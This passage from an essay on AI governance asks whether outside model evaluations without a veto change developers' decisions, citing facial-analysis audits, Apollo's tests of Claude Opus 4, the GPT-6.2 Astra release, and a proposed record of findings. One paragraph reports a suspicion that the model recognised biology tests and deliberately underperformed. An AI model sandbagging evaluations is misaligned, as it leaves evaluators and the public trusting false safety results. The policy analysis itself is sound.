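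Facial analysis software provides some of the best direct evidence for this view. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from two companies that the earlier study had not named.

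| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released improved versions within seven months. They might have improved anyway, and nobody knows how well Amazon's and Kairos's products did at the time of the first test. Still, the large gap suggests that public criticism had an effect even without a veto, although the companies sold the faulty products in the meantime. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers needed only ordinary customer access and could easily check whether a repair had worked. Repeating Apollo's tests on the final Claude Opus 4 would have been harder without Anthropic's help, at least before its release.

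Publication also puts the most pressure on companies that publish the most. Fortune (2025) covered Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic had published it. The same article noted that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for late or missing model cards. If bad publicity from an honest report harms a developer more than criticism for having no report, the developer will learn to publish less.

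Opponents of this approach think an evaluation without a veto mostly improves the appearance of a decision the developer has already made. A customer who reads that a respected nonprofit tested a model may assume the nonprofit approved of it. Apollo Research presents credibility as one of the benefits of outside review. That credibility is useful to the public if the outsider can also report an unfavourable conclusion and the report appears early enough to matter.

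The timing of GPT-6.2 Astra's release shows why critics worry. OpenAI named its first embedded assessors on 16 November 2026 and released the model the next day, weeks before Transluce was due to start. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch also came days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. A customer could easily have felt reassured by assessments that had not yet produced findings about the new model. But the timing may have been a coincidence, and the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and other outsiders had tested GPT-6.2 before its release.

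Those tests also show a problem with vetoes. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-6.2 Astra had got slightly worse at some biological tasks, SecureBio found improvements in some areas and declines in others, and another outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. If every group had a veto, the most alarmed one would always decide the outcome, but giving a veto to only one group would give developers a strong reason to lobby for the most relaxed. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, in which case a favourable result might not have justified approval.

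An evaluator's mistakes would also do more harm if it had a veto. Apollo's scenarios for Claude Opus 4 were artificial, and a final decision based on them alone could have blocked a model that behaved well in ordinary use. A temporary hold could still be useful. Apollo, for instance, could have been allowed to delay Claude Opus 4 for up to ten working days while it repeated its tests on the final version. Anthropic would still have made the decision, but with evidence about the model it planned to release.

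### Evidence that could settle the dispute

OpenAI says outside assessments help inform its decisions. The claim is plausible, but a few well-known cases are not enough to establish how often an outside finding changes what a developer does. Measuring this would require a record of each serious finding and the decision that followed.

For each finding, the record would need the version tested, the severity of the fault, the evaluator's advice and the planned release date when the developer received it. It would also need the actual release date, any repairs, and the result of the same test on the released version. Without the planned date, nobody could tell a delay from an ordinary change of schedule. OpenAI partly did this for its gpt-oss models by reporting which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. A record for Claude Opus 4 would have no result for the repeat test.

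Suppose such a record contained 40 equally serious findings, and the public could read 20 of them before release. If developers delayed or repaired the model in 12 of the public cases but only 4 of the private ones, that would support the view that publication matters. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If developers released nearly every model on the planned date without repairing the fault, and cited the evaluators in their launch announcements, the evidence would favour the critics.

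Even this comparison could mislead, because the findings that developers let evaluators publish may be the easiest to fix. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing at random which of the less dangerous findings to publish before release and which to publish a month later. The record would also miss faults that a developer, expecting a public report, fixed before any outsider arrived. To detect these early fixes, researchers would need the developer's internal test results from before and after it agreed to let evaluators publish.
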